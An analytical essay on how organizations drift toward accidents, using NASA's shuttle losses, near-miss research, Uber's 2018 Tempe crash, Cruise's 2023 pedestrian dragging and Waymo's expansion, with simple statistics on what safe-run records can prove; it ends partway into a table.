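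Photo analysts found the strike the day after launch, but none of their cameras showed the impact clearly. One had lost track of Columbia, another was out of focus and a third showed only the top of the wing. The military had equipment that could photograph the orbiter in space, and people at NASA and its contractors made three separate requests to use it:

1. On 17 January Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center. Hale called a military representative there on 22 January and asked mission control to make the request official.
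2. On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, called Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston, because White's employees were worried. Austin telephoned a military support office but said he was only gathering information.
3. Also on 21 January, Rodney Rocha emailed his manager in the engineering department. Rocha was one of two leaders of the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the strike. Because his request went through engineering and not the mission's chain of command, shuttle managers saw it as something engineers would like, not something the mission needed.

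The requests stopped on the morning of 22 January. After Austin told Ham what he and Hale had done, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They all said no, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and she later said she had not known its members wanted pictures.

The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal of Rocha's request, although it was partly a response to Hale's. A contractor manager told the team's other leader that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", a phrase team members could not explain to the Board. The engineers needed pictures to judge the damage, but they had to show that it was serious before they could get them. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand the night before Challenger's launch. Rocha wrote an email calling the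 decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

Going through the safety staff did not get the request approved either. When a colleague raised it with O'Connor, he deferred to the shuttle managers. Managers had already decided that the strike was not a safety issue, so on 29 January another headquarters official agreed to accept military help only if it did not interfere with other work, and the military took no pictures.

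Much of the engineers' uncertainty also disappeared as their analysis moved up the organization. They estimated tile damage with a formula called Crater, which Boeing had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger than that. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. They paid less attention to the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, for which they extrapolated from tests with ice.

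On 24 January the team reported that it had found no safety issue, but stressed how uncertain its analysis was. So many engineers came to the briefing that some stood in the hallway. An hour later, a manager summarized the results for Ham's team without the engineers' charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but by the end the group was treating the foam strike as a matter of replacing tiles. The official minutes left out the discussion of the strike.

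Most of this fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, since the warnings became weaker as they passed through separate departments and short summaries. But Ham also chose to cancel the request without asking the engineers doing the analysis. Some engineers also stopped believing that Columbia was in danger. On 27 January, Rocha and several colleagues agreed that there was no safety issue, although most of the engineers involved still wanted pictures.

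Managers also thought pictures would be of little use. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said NASA could do nothing even if it saw damage. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's equipment could show. The Board later described a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew.

### Rasmussen's invisible boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had already described how ordinary pressures can move an organization towards an accident. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures daily work as taking place within three boundaries. The organization fails financially if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and the work stops being safe if it crosses the third.

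Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, while workers look for ways to save effort. People constantly try small changes, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. These pressures favour changes that save money or effort, so working practices tend to move towards the safety boundary over time.

Organizations notice overspending and exhausted staff fairly quickly, but Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that people do not know exactly where the safety boundary is. They have to rely on where they think it is. Backup protections can make the boundary harder to find, because dropping one of several safeguards usually has no immediate effect. One department's safety margin may therefore depend on safeguards that another department has already dropped. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, after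 people in different departments had made separate decisions about loading, passengers, schedules and docking.

Budget and staff cuts at NASA had weakened the camera network that should have filmed the foam strike. Seven flight controllers on Columbia's mission had out-of-date certifications. The Mission Management Team met on five days of the 16-day flight, although the rules required daily meetings. These lapses are drift, but they fit Rasmussen's model better than Vaughan's because they did not require anyone to study an anomaly and declare it acceptable.

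Rasmussen's diagram has no scale, so it cannot show how close an organization is to the boundary before an accident, though it is easy to say afterward that the organization had moved too close. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes two related objections. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, points out that people may depart from procedures just as often before safe outcomes as before accidents. Erik Hollnagel, also a safety researcher, argues that variations in how people work usually lead to "a drift to success" as they learn to handle uncertainty. His argument is a fair objection to treating every shortcut as a warning, but it applies less well to foam, because NASA had not learned to control the shedding, which stayed at roughly the same level throughout the shuttle's life.

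Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them and use them up. He thought safety campaigns could move work back from the boundary of safe operation, but only while they continued. He preferred to show people where the boundary lies and let them practise working near it. If he was right, reforms that depend on constant effort should weaken once budgets tighten and attention moves elsewhere.

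### What became of the reforms after Challenger

*History As Cause*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, presents Challenger and Columbia as two cases of normalization of deviance. The Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the first accident. Vaughan helped write the chapter, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. But the Board's conclusion can also be tested against what happened to the main reforms that the Presidential Commission recommended in 1986.

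| Reform recommended in 1986 | Position by 2003 |
|---|---|
| Redesign the booster joint | NASA had done so, and no redesigned joint had failed |
| Match the number of flights to available resources | The schedule again demanded more than staff could comfortably deliver |
| Strengthen central control of the shuttle programme | NASA moved control to headquarters, then back to Houston in 1996 |
| Create an independent safety office | The office existed, but safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for resources |
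| Record readiness reviews and mission management meetings | Transcripts existed, but the minutes of a crucial meeting omitted the foam strike |

Unlike the redesigned joint, the organizational reforms needed money and support every year to keep working. During the 1990s, NASA's budget was shrinking and the agency was trying to run the shuttle more cheaply. The Board held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the conditions they had imposed. This history fits what Rasmussen expected, although one agency's experience cannot show that hardware fixes always outlast organizational ones.

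The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. The problems it listed included reliance on past success in place of proper engineering, and an informal chain of command outside the official rules. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. The authority would own the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and have sole power to grant waivers. Under this arrangement, Dittemore's board could not have decided on its own to classify the October 2002 foam loss as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

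NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named specialists. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, the agency replaced that system with one that worked through its field centres. The new system was less independent, though engineers kept a separate route for raising objections.

The first shuttle flight after Columbia, in July 2005, lost a large piece of foam from another part of the tank. NASA paused flights again and redesigned the tank before the next one, BTW Media reports. Before that next flight, in 2006, the chief engineer and O'Connor both opposed launching because they were still worried about foam elsewhere on the tank. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the orbiter. Unlike Rocha's unsent email, their objections reached the person making the decision, but Griffin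 was also responsible for completing the station, so the same person still oversaw both safety and schedule.

The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia all returned safely, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those flights without losing another shuttle.

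## How survived near misses lower the estimate of risk

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. People can take it as a warning, because the harm nearly happened, or as a success, because it didn't. NASA's managers came to treat flights with eroded O-rings or lost foam as successes, and they cited the safe landings as a reason to keep flying. Normalization of deviance depends on this second interpretation, because if every near miss raised the estimate of risk, people would accept less deviation after an anomaly instead of more.

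### Near misses rated as successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people judge a near miss by its outcome. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, but rated the manager who had failed significantly differently. The NASA staff judged the managers the same way the students did, despite working in a hazardous field.

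Dillon and Tinsley think that when a manager who narrowly escaped a failure gets the same praise as one who planned well, both the manager and the organization lose a chance to learn. The manager has no reason to work differently on the next project.

Pilots judge other pilots in much the same way, according to PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*. Participants in the experiment read about flights that took off into the same conditions. Some flights were uneventful, some had a close call, and in others the pilot accidentally entered weather that required flying on instruments, and crashed. Participants thought the pilots with uneventful flights had made better decisions and taken less risk than those who crashed. They judged the pilots who had close calls much like those whose flights were uneventful.

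### Riskier choices afterwards

In their second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley looked at what people do after learning of a near miss. Participants operated a simulated rover, entering its activities day by day, and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. In one experiment, everyone received data on failures, but one group's version omitted the last paragraph, which described a near miss. The people who read that paragraph had more information about the danger than the other group, yet they were more likely to choose the riskier option.

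Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They had also considered whether participants were responding sensibly to new evidence, since a rover that has survived once may be tougher than its operators feared. They speculate that the feeling of safety comes from association, while people work out the probability by applying rules. If they are right, an organization's official risk figures may stay the same while its staff become more willing to take the risk, and anyone who checks only the figures will miss the change.

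*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the riskier choices people make after near misses to base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how often something generally happens. Kirshner used four studies to test the hypothesis that people rely more on the details of the case in front of them when they think in concrete terms. If it is right, it is a problem for incident reviews, which have to spend much of their time on concrete details. For example, a team can explain exactly why a car stopped in time and still not ask how often cars in that position fail to stop.

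### "It held" and "it almost failed"

Some near misses make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tried to explain why only some near misses have this effect, using situations such as a cruise threatened by a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. *Close encounters*, Dillon's later summary of this research, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as evidence that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened.

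The same near miss can be described as a success or as a near failure. Suppose a robotaxi stops half a metre from a cyclist who has ridden through a red light. One engineer reports that the car detected the cyclist and braked in time, and another that it would have hit the cyclist if the road had been wet. Both reports are accurate, but readers of the first are more likely to conclude that the braking system needs no attention.

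Dillon reports that people who see a past event as a resilient near miss are less likely to take precautions than people who don't. Describing the harm that nearly occurred counteracts this. But Sandman (2014), a specialist in risk communication, points out that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take only about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. A frightening incident report may therefore prevent false reassurance without making staff more careful than they were before the incident.

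Evidence from real hurricanes also suggests that a narrow escape does not always make people complacent. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, whose work Dillon describes, found that this false alarm had only a minor effect on whether people evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year. However, these people had taken a precaution that proved unnecessary, which is different from taking a risk and escaping harm.

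### When it is reasonable to feel reassured

Sandman also defends some of the people who relax after a near miss. Safety professionals usually know roughly how many near misses occur for each accident, so for them more near misses mean an accident is more likely. Someone who doesn't know that ratio can reasonably treat each near miss as evidence that accidents are rare.

Suppose an engineer thinks that a new kind of fault leads to disaster either one time in five or one time in a hundred, and considers the two equally likely. Ten faults then pass without a disaster. The chance of that is about 11 per cent if the higher figure is right and 90 per cent if the lower one is. The engineer should now lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. But if records from many similar machines had already established that one fault in five ends in disaster, ten more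 faults without a disaster would be luck and should hardly change the estimate.

Even in the first case, the engineer has learned only that the fault is less likely to be disastrous when it happens, and the risk also depends on how often it happens. If the designers expected no such faults and ten have occurred in a hundred runs, the system is more dangerous than they thought. On the engineer's revised estimate, about 3 per cent of faults end in disaster, or roughly one disaster in 330 runs, whereas the designers assumed there would be none. An organization that moves its baseline after each escape misses this comparison, because it no longer counts the fault itself as bad news.

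Sandman also warns about hindsight. If a tank explodes, its history of close calls is informative only if tanks that didn't explode had fewer, and nobody catalogues near misses that weren't followed by an accident.

### From individuals to organizations

The rating and rover experiments measured how people respond to invented events. The researchers told participants what had nearly gone wrong, but in a company somebody first has to recognize that an event was a near miss, write it down and get the right people to read it. A simulation also cannot reproduce the years over which NASA's standards loosened, or how delaying a launch affects someone's career.

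The experiments also don't test group decisions, as Dillon acknowledges. They don't show which view will prevail when some members of a review board remember an event as proof that the system held and others remember it as a narrow escape. A board might correct an individual's mistake because one worried member speaks up, or it might make the mistake harder to challenge by recording it as an agreed position. The experiments therefore support the part of Vaughan's account in which people read an escape as a success, but they don't test how an organization turns that reading into a standard.

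Studies of real organizations fill part of this gap. Dillon, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, NASA's Edward Rogers and colleagues examined anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that NASA recognized near misses more often when its leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's significance. Madsen attributes this to employees being good at working out what their managers really value.

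This result comes from reports, so it is hard to tell whether staff noticed more near misses in those periods or were more willing to record them. Likewise, a fall in reported near misses may mean that the system has become safer or that people have stopped treating its faults as worth reporting.

Airlines improve after close calls, though not as much as they could, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), which reports on research by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley. The researchers also describe how success makes organizations complacent, as decision-makers settle into established routines and put less effort into looking for improvements.

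*Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compared how people operated a real rover, NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. It identified four aspects of the rover's operation that were sensitive to changes in perceived risk, including how far the rover travelled and how often operators used its autonomous driving. This suggests that perceived risk affects how much autonomy operators give a machine. But this is a single case, and the damage was visible, so the operators did not have to recognize a near miss.

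### Trimming the margin until something breaks

Success can make people less careful even without near misses. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger* that repeated success changes how likely decision-makers think another success is. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly conflicting goals, but both try to learn from experience. After a long run of successes, a safety margin starts to look like waste. A manager who trims it saves time or money immediately, and the next run will probably succeed anyway. That success seems to justify the cut and makes another more likely.

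Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning. It lowers the probability of success each time, and they argue that it continues until there is a serious failure. Experience is a poor guide here because the risk can rise a lot before anyone sees a loss. Suppose an operation fails once in a thousand runs, and after every ten runs managers make a cut that doubles the failure rate. After three cuts the rate is eight times as high, but the chance of completing all forty runs, ten at each rate, without a failure is still 86 per cent.

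Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, sees a similar effect carrying over from one programme to the next. In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019), he suggests that the success of the Apollo moon landings made NASA overconfident and careless, and cites the shuttle as an extreme example of how over-optimistic advocacy can harm a project.

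Organizations don't always keep fine-tuning until something breaks. They can stop if they recognize the danger, as shuttle managers did when they grounded the fleet in 2002. Fine-tuning also doesn't always involve normalization of deviance, because managers can trim a margin when every result has been as predicted. This drift is harder to spot, since there may be no damaged part or incident report to argue about.

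### What 24 safe flights can rule out

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100 or 200, according to Hackaday's *Books You Should Read Feynman's Appendix to the Challenger Disaster Report* (2017). The flight record could not show which estimate was right.

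To see why, suppose every flight has the same chance of loss, *p*, and that one flight's outcome does not affect another's. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest loss rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

A shuttle with an 11.7 per cent chance of being lost on each flight would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 24 flights in a row. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights is 79 per cent, so they too should have expected a perfect record. It would take about 300,000 flights without a loss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the managers' estimate was not too low.

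Even the limit of 11.7 per cent holds only if the next flight is like the previous ones, and Challenger's last flight was not. Only four of the 24 earlier flights had launched with the joints at 63°F (17°C) or below, and using four flights instead of 24 in the same formula gives a limit of 53 per cent for cool launches. No flight had launched anywhere near 31°F, so the formula sets no limit for a launch that cold.

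The same problem arises whenever a company lets a system operate in new conditions. Suppose a company's robotaxis have completed 10,000 trips on city streets without a serious crash. The formula gives an upper limit of about 0.03 per cent on the risk of a serious crash per trip. The company then wants to send the cars onto motorways. If only 20 of the earlier trips included a motorway, the upper limit for motorway trips is about 14 per cent.

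The company's engineers can still learn something from the city trips, because the cars have the same sensors and much of the same software. But they need to show which results also apply on motorways. A car travelling twice as fast needs about four times the distance to brake. An unexpected stop in a lane may only annoy other drivers on a slow street, but it can cause a serious crash on a motorway. Stops like those the engineers logged as harmless in the city could therefore be near misses on a motorway.

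With an AI agent, a new permission can have the same effect immediately. Suppose a bookkeeper's agent has processed 500 invoices without losing any money, so the formula puts the chance of a loss at no more than 0.6 per cent an invoice. In ten of those cases the agent copied a bank account number wrongly, but a person noticed before making the payment. The bookkeeper then allows the agent to pay suppliers directly. If its 2 per cent error rate stays the same and the firm handles 40 invoices a week, there is a 55 per cent chance that the agent will send at least one payment to the wrong account in the first week.

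The agent is as accurate as before, but nobody checks its work before the money leaves the account. The new permission may also attract people who send false invoices, which the agent might never have handled. To revalidate the agent, the bookkeeper could have it prepare payments for a trial period while a person confirms each one, as long as she counts the mistakes that person catches.

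## Removed safeguards at Uber and rapid expansion at Cruise

Uber's self-driving test cars had an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

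The Uber crash is better documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, examined Uber's earlier decisions as well as the crash. The main review of the Cruise crash came from a law firm the company had hired, and it dealt largely with what Cruise told regulators afterwards.

### What the car did in Tempe

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing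 the road.

Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross the street outside a crosswalk. The company knew that people did this, because its operators routinely encountered them and practised with motorized dummies during training.

The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, which was meant to leave time to check for a false alarm or for the operator to take over. Nothing alerted the operator to the delay, and the car traveled about 60 feet (18 m) during it. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late to prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

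The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### Four safeguards and one operator

By the time of the crash, Uber was relying on the operator to make up for several other safeguards it had removed or weakened.

| Safeguard | When it changed | Reason given | What was supposed to compensate |
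|---|---|---|---|
| Second operator in the car | September–October 2017 | A tablet made note-taking simpler, and Uber could run more cars | The remaining operator, using the tablet |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | No date given; off whenever Uber's software was driving | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Uber's software and the operator |
| Immediate hard braking by Uber's software | Probably November 2017 | False alarms could cause violent braking | The operator |
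| Checks on operators | No date given; spot checks were infrequent | None | Operators reporting themselves and each other |

When there were two operators, one watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The tablet made recording easier, but a single operator now had to look away from the road to use it. One engineer compared this to looking at a phone 10 to 15 per cent of the time, according to Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018.

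Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's braking. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. But after the crash Uber changed the frequency of its radars, and the two companies worked out which system should have priority. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy pedestrian or hit it much more slowly.

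The date of the braking change comes from a November 2017 email, seen by Business Insider, in which engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. The restriction in the email is broader than the one-second delay that the NTSB found, so the engineers may have changed the restriction before the crash.

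Two days before the email, Uber's product team had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned public demonstration. The unit's leaders also wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, who they feared might close the programme. Gentler braking would have given passengers a smoother ride, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the engineers restricted braking for that reason. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that the choice could have looked reasonable because good safety drivers would brake for any real hazard.

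Uber could have checked whether its operators were that good, because cameras in the cars recorded them. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of the Tempe operator before the crash. Uber also encouraged operators to report each other, but once they worked alone, no colleague was in the car to notice a phone.

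Suppose the software fails to avoid a collision and three backups remain: the operator, a colleague and Volvo's braking. If each backup fails independently one time in ten, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. Removing Volvo's braking raises that to one in a hundred, and removing the colleague as well raises it to one in ten. Whoever removes a backup can point to those that remain, but each removal makes a collision ten times as likely.

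Uber's backups were not independent, which increased the risk. A colleague would have watched the road and reminded the operator to watch it too. People also get worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

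The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

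### Whether Uber had a standard to drift from

Uber probably does not meet even the first of the four conditions for normalization of deviance, that a standard existed. The company had operating rules, including the phone ban and limits on speed, roads and weather. But it had no formal plan for assessing risk, and the NTSB describes no rule about how many backups a car needed or how reliable the software had to be before Uber could remove one. If it had no such rules, Uber could take on more risk without departing from any standard of its own.

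The two-operator rule was a standard, but Uber changed it openly for operational reasons rather than noticing repeated breaches and coming to accept them. It did not accept phone use either, since it punished the operators it caught. Its drug-testing policy is closer to what Vaughan described, because staff often failed to carry out the tests. The Tempe operator was never tested, even after the crash. However, there is no record of anyone deciding that the missed tests were acceptable, and the NTSB found that operator impairment played no part in the crash.

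The braking software is the strongest match. Engineers knew that it reacted to hazards that weren't there, and they chose to suppress the reaction and rely on the operator so that they could keep testing on public roads. This meets the second and third conditions if reacting to false hazards counts as a departure from a standard. But neither the NTSB nor Business Insider shows Uber using one accepted fault as the baseline for judging the next, which the fourth condition requires.

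An engineer told Business Insider that one team would not know when another had disabled a feature. If that is accurate, Uber's history is closer to Rasmussen's account of drift, in which one department relies on a safety margin that another has already used up. The crash also came only about five months after Uber began using single operators, while NASA took years to accept damage to its O-rings.

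At least one manager thought the risk was unacceptable. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller of Uber's testing-operations group emailed executives and lawyers to warn that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He recommended bringing back the second operator, The Verge (2018) reported. He also complained that Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, according to Smart Cities Dive.

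Uber's records, as the NTSB describes them, are less alarming. They list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, not counting the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have included damage from when people were driving, or incidents that never reached those records. His email proves the executives were warned, but it arrived too late to show whether they would have acted on it.

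### Cruise's expansion in 2023

Cruise needed state permits for its driverless cars in California, whereas Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the cars could drive without a person inside, and the California Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry paying passengers. In December 2022, Cruise asked the commission to let it expand its driverless service (Cruise, 2022). Its letter listed the commission's four goals for such services, none of which mentioned pedestrians or emergency crews: passenger safety, benefits for all Californians, better transport options and lower emissions.

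Cruise expanded quickly over the following months, adding cars in San Francisco and growing in Texas and Arizona. The expansion mattered a great deal to General Motors because Cruise was integral to its plan to sell only electric vehicles by 2035, according to Fortune (2024).

Problems appeared in public as Cruise's service grew. In January 2023, after complaints about a Cruise car in a bicycle lane in Austin, the company said the car would not have entered the lane if a cyclist had been there, Fortune (2023) reported. Cruise was giving a reassuring interpretation of a near miss, although the statement doesn't show what its engineers concluded privately. Austin officials could not impose their own restrictions because the state had reserved that power for itself.

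San Francisco's fire department complained of dozens of incidents in which driverless cars from Cruise or its rival Waymo blocked emergency vehicles or interfered with crews. On 10 August, the commission nevertheless allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

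This sequence doesn't fit normalization of deviance very well. The commission expanded the service openly after hearing objections, and the DMV cut the service back after a collision. But the DMV had no authority over Cruise's cars in other states. The cut also meant that fewer cars could have problems on the road, but it didn't make any individual car safer.

### Known weaknesses with children and holes

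In November 2023, after Cruise had suspended driverless operations, The Intercept published details from Cruise's internal safety documents. According to one assessment, the cars might not take extra care around children, Gizmodo (2023) reported. After simulated tests, Cruise could not rule out that a fully autonomous car might have struck a child, according to Futurism. SFist (2023) reported that the documents also described the cars' trouble detecting large holes in the road, and that one car had almost driven into a hole with construction workers in it.

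According to one memo, Cruise responded to the danger to children by running fewer driverless cars during the day, when children were more likely to be out. This lowered the risk without correcting the fault, so the company had recognized a weakness and found a way to keep operating with it.

A spokesman, Erik Moser, told The Intercept that the estimated risk had been one potential collision with a child every 300 million miles and that Cruise had since improved on it. According to Newsio (2023), he added that the cars had never hit a child on the road. That record could not have confirmed the estimate, because by the same reasoning as for the shuttle's 24 safe flights, Cruise would have needed about 900 million miles without such a collision to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was no higher. Its few hundred robotaxis had driven only a small fraction of that distance, so the estimate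 must have depended mainly on modelling or simulation.

### The dragging of 2 October

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly treated the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

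Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer by reaching what *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) calls a "Minimal Risk Condition". The paper explains that the manoeuvre went wrong because the car had not detected the woman underneath it. NASA's leak checks on the O-rings had backfired in a similar way.

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, disputes Cruise's description of the first impact as unavoidable. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car had several ways to avoid it, but the software did not recognize that the woman was about to be hit in the next lane. The software then lost track of her, even though parts of her legs were still in a camera's view. Koopman also points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for a remote worker's approval before moving, or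 by keeping a safety driver in the car.

Cruise didn't volunteer the dragging when it first described the crash. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson (2024), in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The lawyers found no evidence that the company had intended to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated procedures and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

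Cruise's staff first thought they had shown California regulators video of the dragging, but internet problems had kept the regulators from seeing that part. When managers learned this, they focused on protecting the company's reputation instead of correcting the record, according to Fortune (2024). California suspended Cruise's driverless permit. The company later cut 24 per cent of its workforce, and its co-founders and nine other leaders left, CBT News reported.

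Some of the confusion looks like structural secrecy. Contractors who monitored the cars remotely seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but the crisis team did not discover it until early the next morning. According to *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident* (Ziniti, 2024), the team's online channel had 75 employees in it, yet nobody watched the full video for hours after it became available. However, structural secrecy does not explain why managers stayed quiet once they knew that regulators had missed the dragging.

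### Missing evidence about Cruise

Cruise meets the first two conditions at least in part. Its permits limited where and when it could operate, and its safety assessments identified weaknesses. But those limits are not a standard for how well a car must recognize children. The press reports don't include a threshold that Cruise had set beforehand, so they are not evidence of how far its cars fell short of one.

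The evidence for the third condition is only indirect. Cruise kept running driverless cars while it knew of the weakness, and Moser defended the estimated risk, which suggests that somebody had judged the risk tolerable. However, the published excerpts don't identify a meeting or signed document that records this judgment. It is also unclear whether Cruise thought it was departing from its standard or believed that running fewer cars by day kept it within that standard.

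These reports contain no evidence for the fourth condition. They do not show that Cruise excused one weakness because it had accepted an earlier one, or that it opened a new city on the grounds that its problems in San Francisco had been harmless. The dragging has no known series of earlier, milder cases comparable to the eroded O-rings. Based on what is publicly known, a better explanation is that the car failed to detect a person after an unusual collision and had nobody on board to intervene.

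Complete incident records might change that judgement, but even the federal regulator lacked them. 404 Media reported that when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians, it described the total number of relevant incidents as "unknown". Without that number, outsiders could not tell whether Cruise was tolerating more close calls per mile as it expanded or just driving more miles.

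## Repeated faults and temporary restrictions as Waymo expanded

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than 95 per cent of robotaxi rides in the United States, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Aleksandar Bauranov's article in Issues in Science and Technology arguing for aviation-style oversight of driverless cars. The company is still expanding, and investigators have not had to go back through its records after a disaster, as they did at NASA after the shuttle accidents. Hindsight is therefore less of a problem than in the NASA case, because nobody knows yet whether Waymo's faults will lead to a serious accident or whether its engineers will correct them in time.

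Waymo offered driverless rides in five cities in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Compton (2026) counted 14 cities by September 2026 in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (650 sq km) of coverage within a week in late October 2026, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

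| Date | Expansion | Faults, recalls and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
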